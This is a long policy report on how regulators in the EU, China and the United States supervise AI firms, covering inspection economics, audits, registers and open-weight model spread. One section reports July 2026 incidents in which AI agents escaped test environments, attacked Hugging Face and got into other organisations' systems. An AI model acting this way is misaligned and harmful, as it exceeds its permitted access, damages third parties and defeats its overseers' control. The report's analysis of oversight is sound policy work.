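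In this model, a step has a true value that nobody knows. Each of *N* agents estimates it with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. One agent is enough for the step to happen, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the step is harmful, each agent has some chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the same formula as before, but here the agents are well-meaning and their estimates have no bias.

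Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse". The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 87 per cent with twelve. Twelve frontier developers deciding separately whether a model is safe to publish are in a similar position. They read the same research and so tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes. But a company that profits from publishing has an additional reason to believe that the model is safe, which raises that chance.

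Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They describe three ways of doing this.

- The agents can share their evidence and reasoning. But they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
- Each agent can ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, an agent with one fellow decision-maker should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one with three others only if it is above 1.
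- Agents can let somebody else decide, even if they privately disagree with the decision. A majority vote works well in the model. With five agents and the figures above, the chance of wrongly going ahead falls from 58 to 3 per cent.

In 1974, a large group of biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on guidelines. AI companies would find a similar agreement harder to reach, because they are competitors with investors to satisfy, and competition law may limit what they can agree on.

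Governments can make the release decision for companies by law, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws may only shift the problem from companies to states, with the most optimistic state permitting what the others forbid. This shift can still help a great deal if there are fewer states than companies. The nine developers with the most capable models are based in two states. If governments misjudge as often as companies do, leaving the decision to those two states reduces the chance of a mistaken release from 79 to 29 per cent. This advantage shrinks as the capability spreads to companies in other states.

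The curse also affects steps that any one party can block. If a treaty needed all 200 states to ratify it, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty would fail 87 per cent of the time. Negotiators can avoid this by letting a treaty take effect after fewer ratifications, though this leaves some states outside.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to the principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past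 societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly offset that hostility. This reply is fair, but it leaves the size of the effect in any real case unknown. The principle is most convincing when a maverick's mistake can't be corrected afterwards, as with publishing a dangerous model's weights.

### Supervising firms without inspecting them all

Tax offices and food inspectors can't visit everyone every year either. They use other methods, most of which depend on the chance of detection.

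Regulators usually need a register of firms before they can choose which ones to inspect. New York's new office will have one for large frontier developers. Registration is easy when firms want to be found, for example because they need a licence to get customers. It works badly when the definition of who must register is vague, or when the firms most worth inspecting have a reason to stay off the list.

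A regulator with a register of firms can choose which ones to review instead of picking at random. Suppose it uses six of its twelve reviews on the six most dangerous of 60 firms. Those six are certain to be reviewed, but the chance for each of the other 54 is 11 per cent, and the largest gain from breaking the rules that the regulator can deter among them falls from 0.6 to 0.33 per cent of turnover. This is worthwhile if the regulator has picked the right six. A compute threshold is a crude version of the same method, and a regulator using one would have picked Aramco ahead of DeepSeek. Keeping some random reviews is a sensible precaution, because they can reveal dangerous firms that the selection rule has missed.

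Self-reporting shifts the work of detection to the companies. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. But a firm that has broken a rule and cares only about money will confess only if the penalty for confessing is smaller than *p* × *f*, the expected penalty for silence. Among 5,862 firms, the fine for confessing would have to be below 0.006 per cent of turnover. A duty to report therefore has little effect where inspections are rare, except on firms that would have been honest anyway or that expect the incident to become public.

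Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection at little cost. According to *Certified Safe*, an employee who defied supervisors first alerted regulators to the devices Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. The American securities regulator awarded more than $500 million to whistleblowers in 2021. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about safety concerns. Employees need protection from dismissal, and somebody in government who understands what they are describing. Whistleblowing is much better suited to large firms, and most British AI companies are micro firms. If each employee who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will report it is 63 per cent when a hundred employees know and 4 per cent when four do.

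Private auditors can add a lot of capacity, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to use them from 2028. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) argues that public enforcers should stop being lenient with corporate wrongdoers merely for hiring outside experts, unless those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to be open about their work. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) examines the established auditors, new entrants and publicly accredited bodies that check compliance with AI rules. It disagrees about liability, concluding that the strict liability proposed for gatekeepers in financial markets does not suit these organisations. It prefers rules on transparency and on how they are run.

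The second view seems more realistic for now. Accountants can check a company's books against long-settled standards, but evaluators still disagree about how to show that a model is safe, and many might refuse the work if they had to pay for every failure. This disagreement is also a reason not to treat a clean model audit as equivalent to a clean financial audit.

Liability lets people who are harmed do some of the enforcement by suing. They have to find out that an AI system harmed them, prove whose it was, and find a defendant with money. A company with assets of £1 million can lose no more than that even if it causes £100 million of damage, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the yearly chance of such damage is one in a thousand, a fair premium is £100,000, which would be most of the average micro firm's AI revenue and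 about a twelfth of the average small firm's. An insurer might also inspect its customers or refuse the riskiest. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few for frontier models. A fault in a shared base model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, and no insurer could cover an extreme catastrophe.

The last method is to place duties on a chokepoint, a supplier or intermediary on which many firms depend. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but could have prevented. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. This method appeals to regulators because they can supervise a few gatekeepers instead of all their customers. It works only if the gatekeeper can recognise misconduct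 at a reasonable cost and the customers it turns away can't easily go to another supplier.

Cloud companies meet these conditions quite well for frontier training. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, so twelve reviews a year could cover each of them twice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the United States require cloud companies to check who their customers are, much as banks must. *Governing Through the Cloud* goes further and proposes four roles for them: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. It argues that they can identify large training runs and estimate how much computing each one uses, largely from information they already have and without looking at confidential data.

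A cloud company can't tell from the same information whether a recruitment tool is unfair to older applicants. It would also struggle to notice someone modifying a small model, and it can't see what runs on a computer in someone's office. Google and Microsoft would also be checking their own laboratories and their competitors. *The New Gatekeepers*, on laws that require large firms to police others, describes this approach as a promising tool for regulators that are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system would give those firms unaccountable power. If a cloud company closes a start-up's account by mistake, the start-up may run out of money before it can appeal.

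### Approving every frontier model

Under approval regulation, no firm may sell its product until a regulator approves it, so the regulator does not rely on sampling. *Certified Safe* sets out a plan, modelled mainly on US aircraft certification, in which a developer needs permission before it trains any model above a compute threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and on tests for each. The developer then runs the tests, and the regulator checks the results and decides whether and how the developer may release the model.

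There may be too many AI firms for regulators to detect and deter violations. *Certified Safe* calls this a "shallow challenge", because training a frontier model might cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, which would keep most companies out. The 2027 forecast still looks about right, though it is at the low end of newer projections.

But a company needs approval for any model that passes the threshold, even one behind the frontier. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the example threshold in *Certified Safe*, costs only about $140 million at the earlier rental price. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 17 models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If the regulator could review twelve models a year, 38 would be waiting by the end of 2028. Under approval regulation, a shortage of reviewers delays honest firms, whereas under inspection it lets violations go undetected.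 Developers would press hard for quicker and lighter reviews. Still, 34 models a year is far fewer than the FDA's 30,000 products, and the aviation regulator has more than 1,400 people working on aircraft certification.

The premise about cost is weaker for dangerous models that are no longer at the frontier. *Certified Safe* makes this point in its next passage, citing a forecast that the cost of matching the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, and to under $100,000 before 2030. The fall to $1 million is a 3.5-fold drop every year. That is within the range of Epoch AI's estimates of how fast better training methods alone cut costs, so the forecast is plausible despite the rise in chip rents in 2026.

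*Certified Safe* concludes that the regulator would have to raise its threshold, or else it would be "regulating any actor with even a few chips". This conflates two effects. Cheaper chips bring more companies over a fixed threshold, but slowly, and eight H100s would still need about a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. The forecast depends mostly on better training methods, which bring dangerous models below the threshold, so the regulator would never see many of the models it was set up to examine. It would be flooded with applications only if it lowered the threshold to cover those models.

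*Certified Safe* suggests several tiers, requiring full approval for the largest projects and perhaps only reporting for smaller ones. It lists the choice of threshold among its "deep" challenges. Tiers would keep the number of full reviews manageable, but for the lower tiers the regulator would still rely on registers, reports and occasional inspections, which are unlikely to detect violations.

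## How regulators have coped in the European Union, China and the United States

The EU supervises AI in two tiers. The European Commission deals with the few companies that provide general-purpose models, and national authorities deal with the many that sell products built on them. China requires companies to register their public AI services. The United States has no general AI regulator and leaves most enforcement to its states.

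### The AI Office and the model providers

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the EU's arrangement a hybrid model. In the earlier example from Lyon, the Commission's AI Office supervises OpenAI as the provider of the model, while French authorities supervise the start-up that sells the emergency-room tool and the hospital that uses it.

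Model providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year and relied on goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet got as far as discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines and take a model off the European market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its powers where these are not sufficient. Before it can fine a company, the Commission must hold formal proceedings in which the company can see the file and answer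 preliminary findings. The rules for these proceedings took effect on 10 August, and the official text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Reports of the AI Office's size seem to conflict because they count different things. A Commission official put the total at 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other sources put the safety team at 36 (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) or at over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reporting a written answer from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge), probably because they counted it at different dates. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French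 non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, but she may have meant just the compliance team or just the safety team, since each is close to that size. Together those two teams have 72 people, about half of the Office. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget.

Thirty-eight safety specialists may be enough to oversee the most capable models. Nine developers make these models, so there are about four specialists per developer, and the Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. By the inspection formula, a regulator in this position can review every firm every year. Touzet similarly concludes that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. But four people can check only a small part of what a company with thousands of staff does. In November several civil society groups warned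 EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers themselves declare, for instance about the compute they use, and called for more capacity to verify these declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal requests. In the first, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the Office's informal dialogues.

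The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

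The training-data summary is a good test of whether companies obey the Act when doing so is easy. Providers of open-weight models must publish one too, and under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only models released before August 2025 get extra time, until August 2027. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it found 39 and graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. It believes that another 20 models should have had a summary and did not. About a third of the models were therefore missing one if each summary counts as one model, but the true share is probably lower because some summaries cover a whole family of models.

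The researchers found some summaries only by accident, on pages far from the rest of a model's documentation. Many providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and none listed the individual websites its own software had copied. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest that the Luna summary might cover both models if Luna is the base model for Sol.

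They found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. The other companies probably expect no consequences for not publishing one, or believe that the rule does not apply to them. Cost can't be the reason, because a summary costs very little to write compared with training a model. Some of the Commission's requests went to companies in Asia, but it has not published their names, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer received one or replied.

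The Lab's figure of 20 is compatible with the Commission's figure of more than 30, because the Lab counted models, while the Commission counted companies and probably looked at more small providers. Either list is fairly easy to compile, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. The chance of detecting a violation of a rule like this therefore stays high even when there are many firms, whereas under ordinary inspections it falls quickly as the number of firms grows. Checking that a summary is accurate is much harder, because only the provider has the data.

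### Questions about the summer's incidents

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). No regulator could have found them without Anthropic's help, because only Anthropic had the records.

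Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post" (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before going public, according to Euronext. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen later confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

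The Commission contacted the two companies after meeting with its scientific panel on 9 October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and whether newer models are harder to monitor.

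It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this exemption applies here. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible as policy, since an escaped agent can do as much damage as a released one. But a court may not accept this reading, and under it a company's duties begin only after something has gone wrong. Officials are considering another argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

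Bloomberg also reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Office had not fined anyone under the AI Act, though that is not long for a case of this kind. But the Commission was dealing with just two companies, both of which were cooperating, and it still didn't know how many incidents there had been. Having few frontier developers makes it easy for a regulator to decide whom to ask, but doesn't help it much in finding out what happened inside them.

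### National authorities and the many

Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, including at least one "market surveillance authority" to check AI systems already on sale. A state with several must make one of them the single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 states had named a contact point, according to Marcelin. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists three of the eight choices (Luxembourg's, Slovenia's and Spain's) as still needing final adoption.

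The situation had improved only slightly by November, fifteen months after the deadline. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on Politico, found that 16 states had still not formally designated an authority. Ten of them had made a provisional choice, and six had made none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. The other 11 states had made a final decision. The Commission can take the 16 states without a formal designation to court, and one member of the European Parliament has asked it to start.

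The delay does less harm because the authorities don't yet have much to enforce. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its labelling rules. But people already need somewhere to complain, and in August a Dane who wanted to report an unlabelled chatbot had no Danish authority to write to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

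Other states have the opposite problem. Ireland designated some 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025). The law firm CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities across the EU, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). The total is far higher than the list of eight contact points suggests, evidently because most of the 2,000 are inspectorates that already supervise products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and that become responsible for AI when it is part of those products. They include the Greek recycling agency and the regional economic inspectorate of Madeira.

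CMS considers the large number of authorities largely unavoidable, because supervising banks includes supervising how they use AI. The EU also has plenty of authorities relative to the number of companies. Even if it had as many AI companies per person as the United Kingdom, which is unlikely, there would be only about 19 companies per authority. But very few of the 2,000 authorities can have staff who know how to test a model, and they may interpret the same rule differently. The Act lets the Commission settle disputes when one country objects to another's measure, and a board of national representatives handles other coordination.

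The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. According to Mondaq, it can inspect companies' premises and interview people there when supervising these systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT falls into the first category, and the Commission has also designated it a very large search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A national authority still supervises a small firm's chatbot that runs on the same OpenAI model.

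This division makes sense because it puts the most widely used products under the regulator that already knows the models behind them. It also adds to the workload of the Office's 145 staff. The 38 extra posts would increase that number by about a quarter, if the EU's budget provides for them.

### China's registers

Most of the firms supervised by China's main regulator of online services, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), must register to do business openly, so the CAC does not have to search for them. It runs two main registers.

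The older one, from March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must file a description of the algorithm and its purpose, together with its own risk assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC adds the algorithm to a public list within 30 working days. The list has grown to several thousand algorithms. Filing is close to a notification, since the service may already be running.

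The second register, for generative AI, works more like approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that use a generative model to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China have had to follow special rules. If the service could influence public opinion, as nearly every public chatbot could in practice, the company must also pass a security assessment before launch. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt.

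Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must sample at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, ethnic hatred, discrimination and breaches of privacy. When testers draw 1,000 of these at random, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer, which includes questions about Chinese politics and culture. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. Provincial officials check the company's documents and test the service themselves before the file goes to the CAC in Beijing.

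By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed this process. Another 306 applications had gone through a lighter registration with local offices, which is open to companies that build on a model already on the national register. China checks the shared model once and requires much less of the firms that rely on it, an approach that the earlier calculation about shared failures supports. If each of the 917 entries on the two lists belonged to a different company, they would cover at most about 15 per cent of the more than 6,200 AI companies that China's industry minister counted.

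The fines are small. A company that registers an algorithm using false documents can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but it also loses its registration. The CAC and its local offices can order a service to suspend operations or close, and can have foreign services blocked.

Much of the system's reach comes from duties on intermediaries. Since January 2023, app stores have had to check whether an app that generates synthetic content has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it hasn't. Since September 2025, they have also had to ask every developer whether its app generates content with AI, and check how the app labels the results. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and, if they find one, mark the content as AI-generated. A handful of companies run the main Chinese app stores, so the CAC can reach thousands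 of small developers through them. In August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

Some firms still stay off the registers. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents. The generative AI lists had fewer than 700 entries at the time. Many of the 3,500 were probably trivial, and not all needed to register, but the comparison suggests that the registers mostly list companies that are willing to register. For the rest, the CAC relies on app stores, complaints and periodic campaigns.

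The tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers, especially political content. They do not show whether a model can break out of a test environment, or how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. China has published guidance on such dangers, but completing the filing is weak evidence that a model is safe in these respects. The registers do list services and the companies responsible for them. The EU's national authorities will not have such a list for most of the firms they supervise.

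### The United States

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have the most detailed rules for frontier developers. The state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are mainly responsible for enforcing them. In California, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's limit of 3 per cent would be $15 million for the same company, and the gap widens as revenue grows.

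California and New York rely heavily on documents that developers write themselves. New York's register and Illinois's audits will add some outside checks. The large developers are well known, so none of the three states has to search for them.

For the thousands of other AI companies, state attorneys general use broad laws that often don't mention AI. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, over claims about the software's accuracy. In 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, partly because its automated system for judging applicants risked discriminating against some of them. Such laws cover every firm that deals with the public, however small, and the state doesn't have to define an AI company. But an attorney general usually acts on complaints, so a harm that nobody notices is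 unlikely to lead to a case.

Attorneys general have also begun to act on the summer's incidents. California has sued OpenAI over the hacking, and Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating (ECO).

The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and Illinois passed its act seven months later. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about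 AI, according to Uuk. Congress is now probably less likely to simply override the state laws, but it could still replace them with a national law that imposes its own duties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries. In September 2024 it announced five cases over AI, mostly about exaggerated claims. One concerned Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, citing the administration's AI policy. It has since begun examining the largest developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic, though such an inquiry can end without any charge.

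The day before, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The signatories include the five American developers with the most capable models, so one meeting covered the American frontier, which would be impossible with 5,000 companies. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it directly. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the FTC might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, though this is untested.

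### The three records compared

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms under the closest supervision | Providers of the most advanced models, perhaps ten | Companies behind 611 generative AI services | Perhaps five to ten large frontier developers, under three state laws |
| Other AI firms | National authorities, with most high-risk rules delayed to December 2027 | Algorithm register, local registration and app-store checks | General consumer and discrimination law |
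| Staff | 145 in the AI Office, 38 of them on AI safety | No public figure | No single agency |
| Main actions by December 2026 | Formal requests to more than 30 companies; no fines | Removals, including action against over 3,500 products in one campaign | Eighteen-day suspension of two Anthropic models; California's lawsuit against OpenAI; FTC inquiry |

The number of firms explains rather little of this. China has many more companies to watch than the EU, yet it has acted against far more of them. An app store can spot a missing registration in a minute, and the CAC can order a removal without first proving in court that the service harmed anyone. The AI Office also moved quickly on a rule of this sort, writing to more than 30 companies about missing summaries within a month of gaining its powers. It has been much slower with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would have to show that their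 risk management was inadequate, and experts disagree about that.

Regulators need more than rules that are easy to check. A company can comply with such rules by publishing a summary that tells the public almost nothing, or by passing China's 2,000 questions with a model that is good at hacking. The rules that matter most for frontier models are probably among the hardest to check, even if only nine companies have to follow them.

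The American suspension of Anthropic's models was the strongest measure any of the three governments is known to have taken against a frontier developer. The Commerce Department could act quickly because it was dealing with a single domestic company and did not have to give its reasons first. Under the EU's procedure, Anthropic would have seen the case file and been able to reply before any fine, but a dangerous model might have stayed on sale for months in the meantime.

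## Open-weight models and the people who modify them

The Commerce Department could cut off everyone who used Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic controlled access to both models. No government could cut off everyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. The argument that only a few frontier developers matter holds only if those developers keep control of their models, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

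### From the developer to private machines

Few organisations publish the weights of capable language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open-weight models and sorts their developers by headquarters. It lists 24 developers, of which 13 are Chinese, nine American and two European. Until a developer uploads the weights, its home state can forbid the release or require tests first. One developer can make a capable model available even if all the others hold back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

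The developer usually uploads the files to Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. Alibaba runs an alternative, ModelScope. A repository can delete a model or require visitors to identify themselves before downloading it, and a court or regulator can order either step. Neither affects the copies that people already have.

Some people who download the model modify it. They may fine-tune it by training it a little further on new data. They may quantise it, storing each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models by combining their weights. Companies, universities and hobbyists all do this, many of them under pseudonyms. A state can give orders to those it can identify, such as the imaginary firm in Nairobi.

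The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. A model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. The largest open-weight model of early to mid-2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, so even at the same compression it needs about 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H100 chips. Renting those at $2 per chip-hour costs $36 an hour. Most users of the largest models therefore depend on a cloud company. A government can order that company to stop serving them, but it has almost no way to detect a small model running on a private computer.

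| Step | How many actors | Who can still be ordered to act | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | About two dozen main developers | The developer, by its home state | Nothing, until the upload |
| Hosting | One main repository and a few others | The repository | Downloads that people have already made |
| Modification | Unknown, probably tens of thousands | Firms and people the state can identify | Modified copies in other people's hands |
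| Running the model | Unknown, possibly millions | Cloud companies, and businesses that use the model openly | Use on private machines |

Removing a model from a repository thus doesn't necessarily remove it from circulation. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page, but other users uploaded copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks the models added to the site between that month and August 2025. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth, with 3.5 per cent of downloads between them.

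A developer that changed its mind about releasing a model would have the same problem. People have made 28,531 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them, so if it withdrew those, 28,477 would remain.

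Deleting a model from the main repository stops people who would only have tried it out of curiosity, but it does little against someone determined to find a copy.

### Three million models and their ancestors

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws on the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. People who upload a derivative model (one made by modifying another model's weights) can tag the model they started from, and the paper uses these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Some family lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations. The real families are larger, because the trees include only the parents that uploaders declared.

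Much of what the original developer wrote about a model is lost as others modify and republish it. The page that describes a derivative is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have a page whose wording shows it was generated by software. Laufer and colleagues could compare licences for 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative, and 15 per cent of the pairs had different ones. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the terms as well, but when it changed, the replacement was most often a standard licence with no such conditions. Some of this is presumably carelessness, but whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on licence conditions to control what happens to its model after a few rounds of copying.

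To see which models people use, Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 models, with 97.6 per cent of all downloads. They then took the 200 most popular models in each of the 265 weeks. Because many models stayed popular for a long time, this gave 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

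Hugging Face (2026) reports a more dramatic and now popular version of this result, in which the top 200 models, or 0.01 per cent, take 49.6 per cent of downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. Both figures evidently come from misreading the weekly sample. The correct share is about 0.15 per cent of models, so downloads are still very concentrated. According to The AI Wire, 1.5 per cent of the site's 2.96 million models had 99.2 per cent of the downloads by August 2026.

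A regulator that watched only the most popular 1.5 per cent of models, some 44,000, could miss dangerous ones, because downloads are a poor guide to danger. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examines the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The most downloaded, with 9.1 per cent of the group's total, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small program that helps search engines compare sentences. Automated software fetches such models repeatedly, while someone planning an attack with a large model needs to download it only once.

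The researchers also disagree about who leads. For models that were at most a year old in August 2025, Longpre and colleagues give Chinese organisations 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. Unaffiliated individual users had 33.8 per cent and online communities 23.8 per cent. The most popular source was a community that repackages other people's models for an application called LM Studio, with 16.4 per cent, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6 per cent. Lambert and Brand credit Chinese developers with 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026, or 56 per cent. Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Longpre and colleagues included image generators and much else, and in this ranking they credited whoever had uploaded the copy, while Lambert and Brand counted only language models from established developers.

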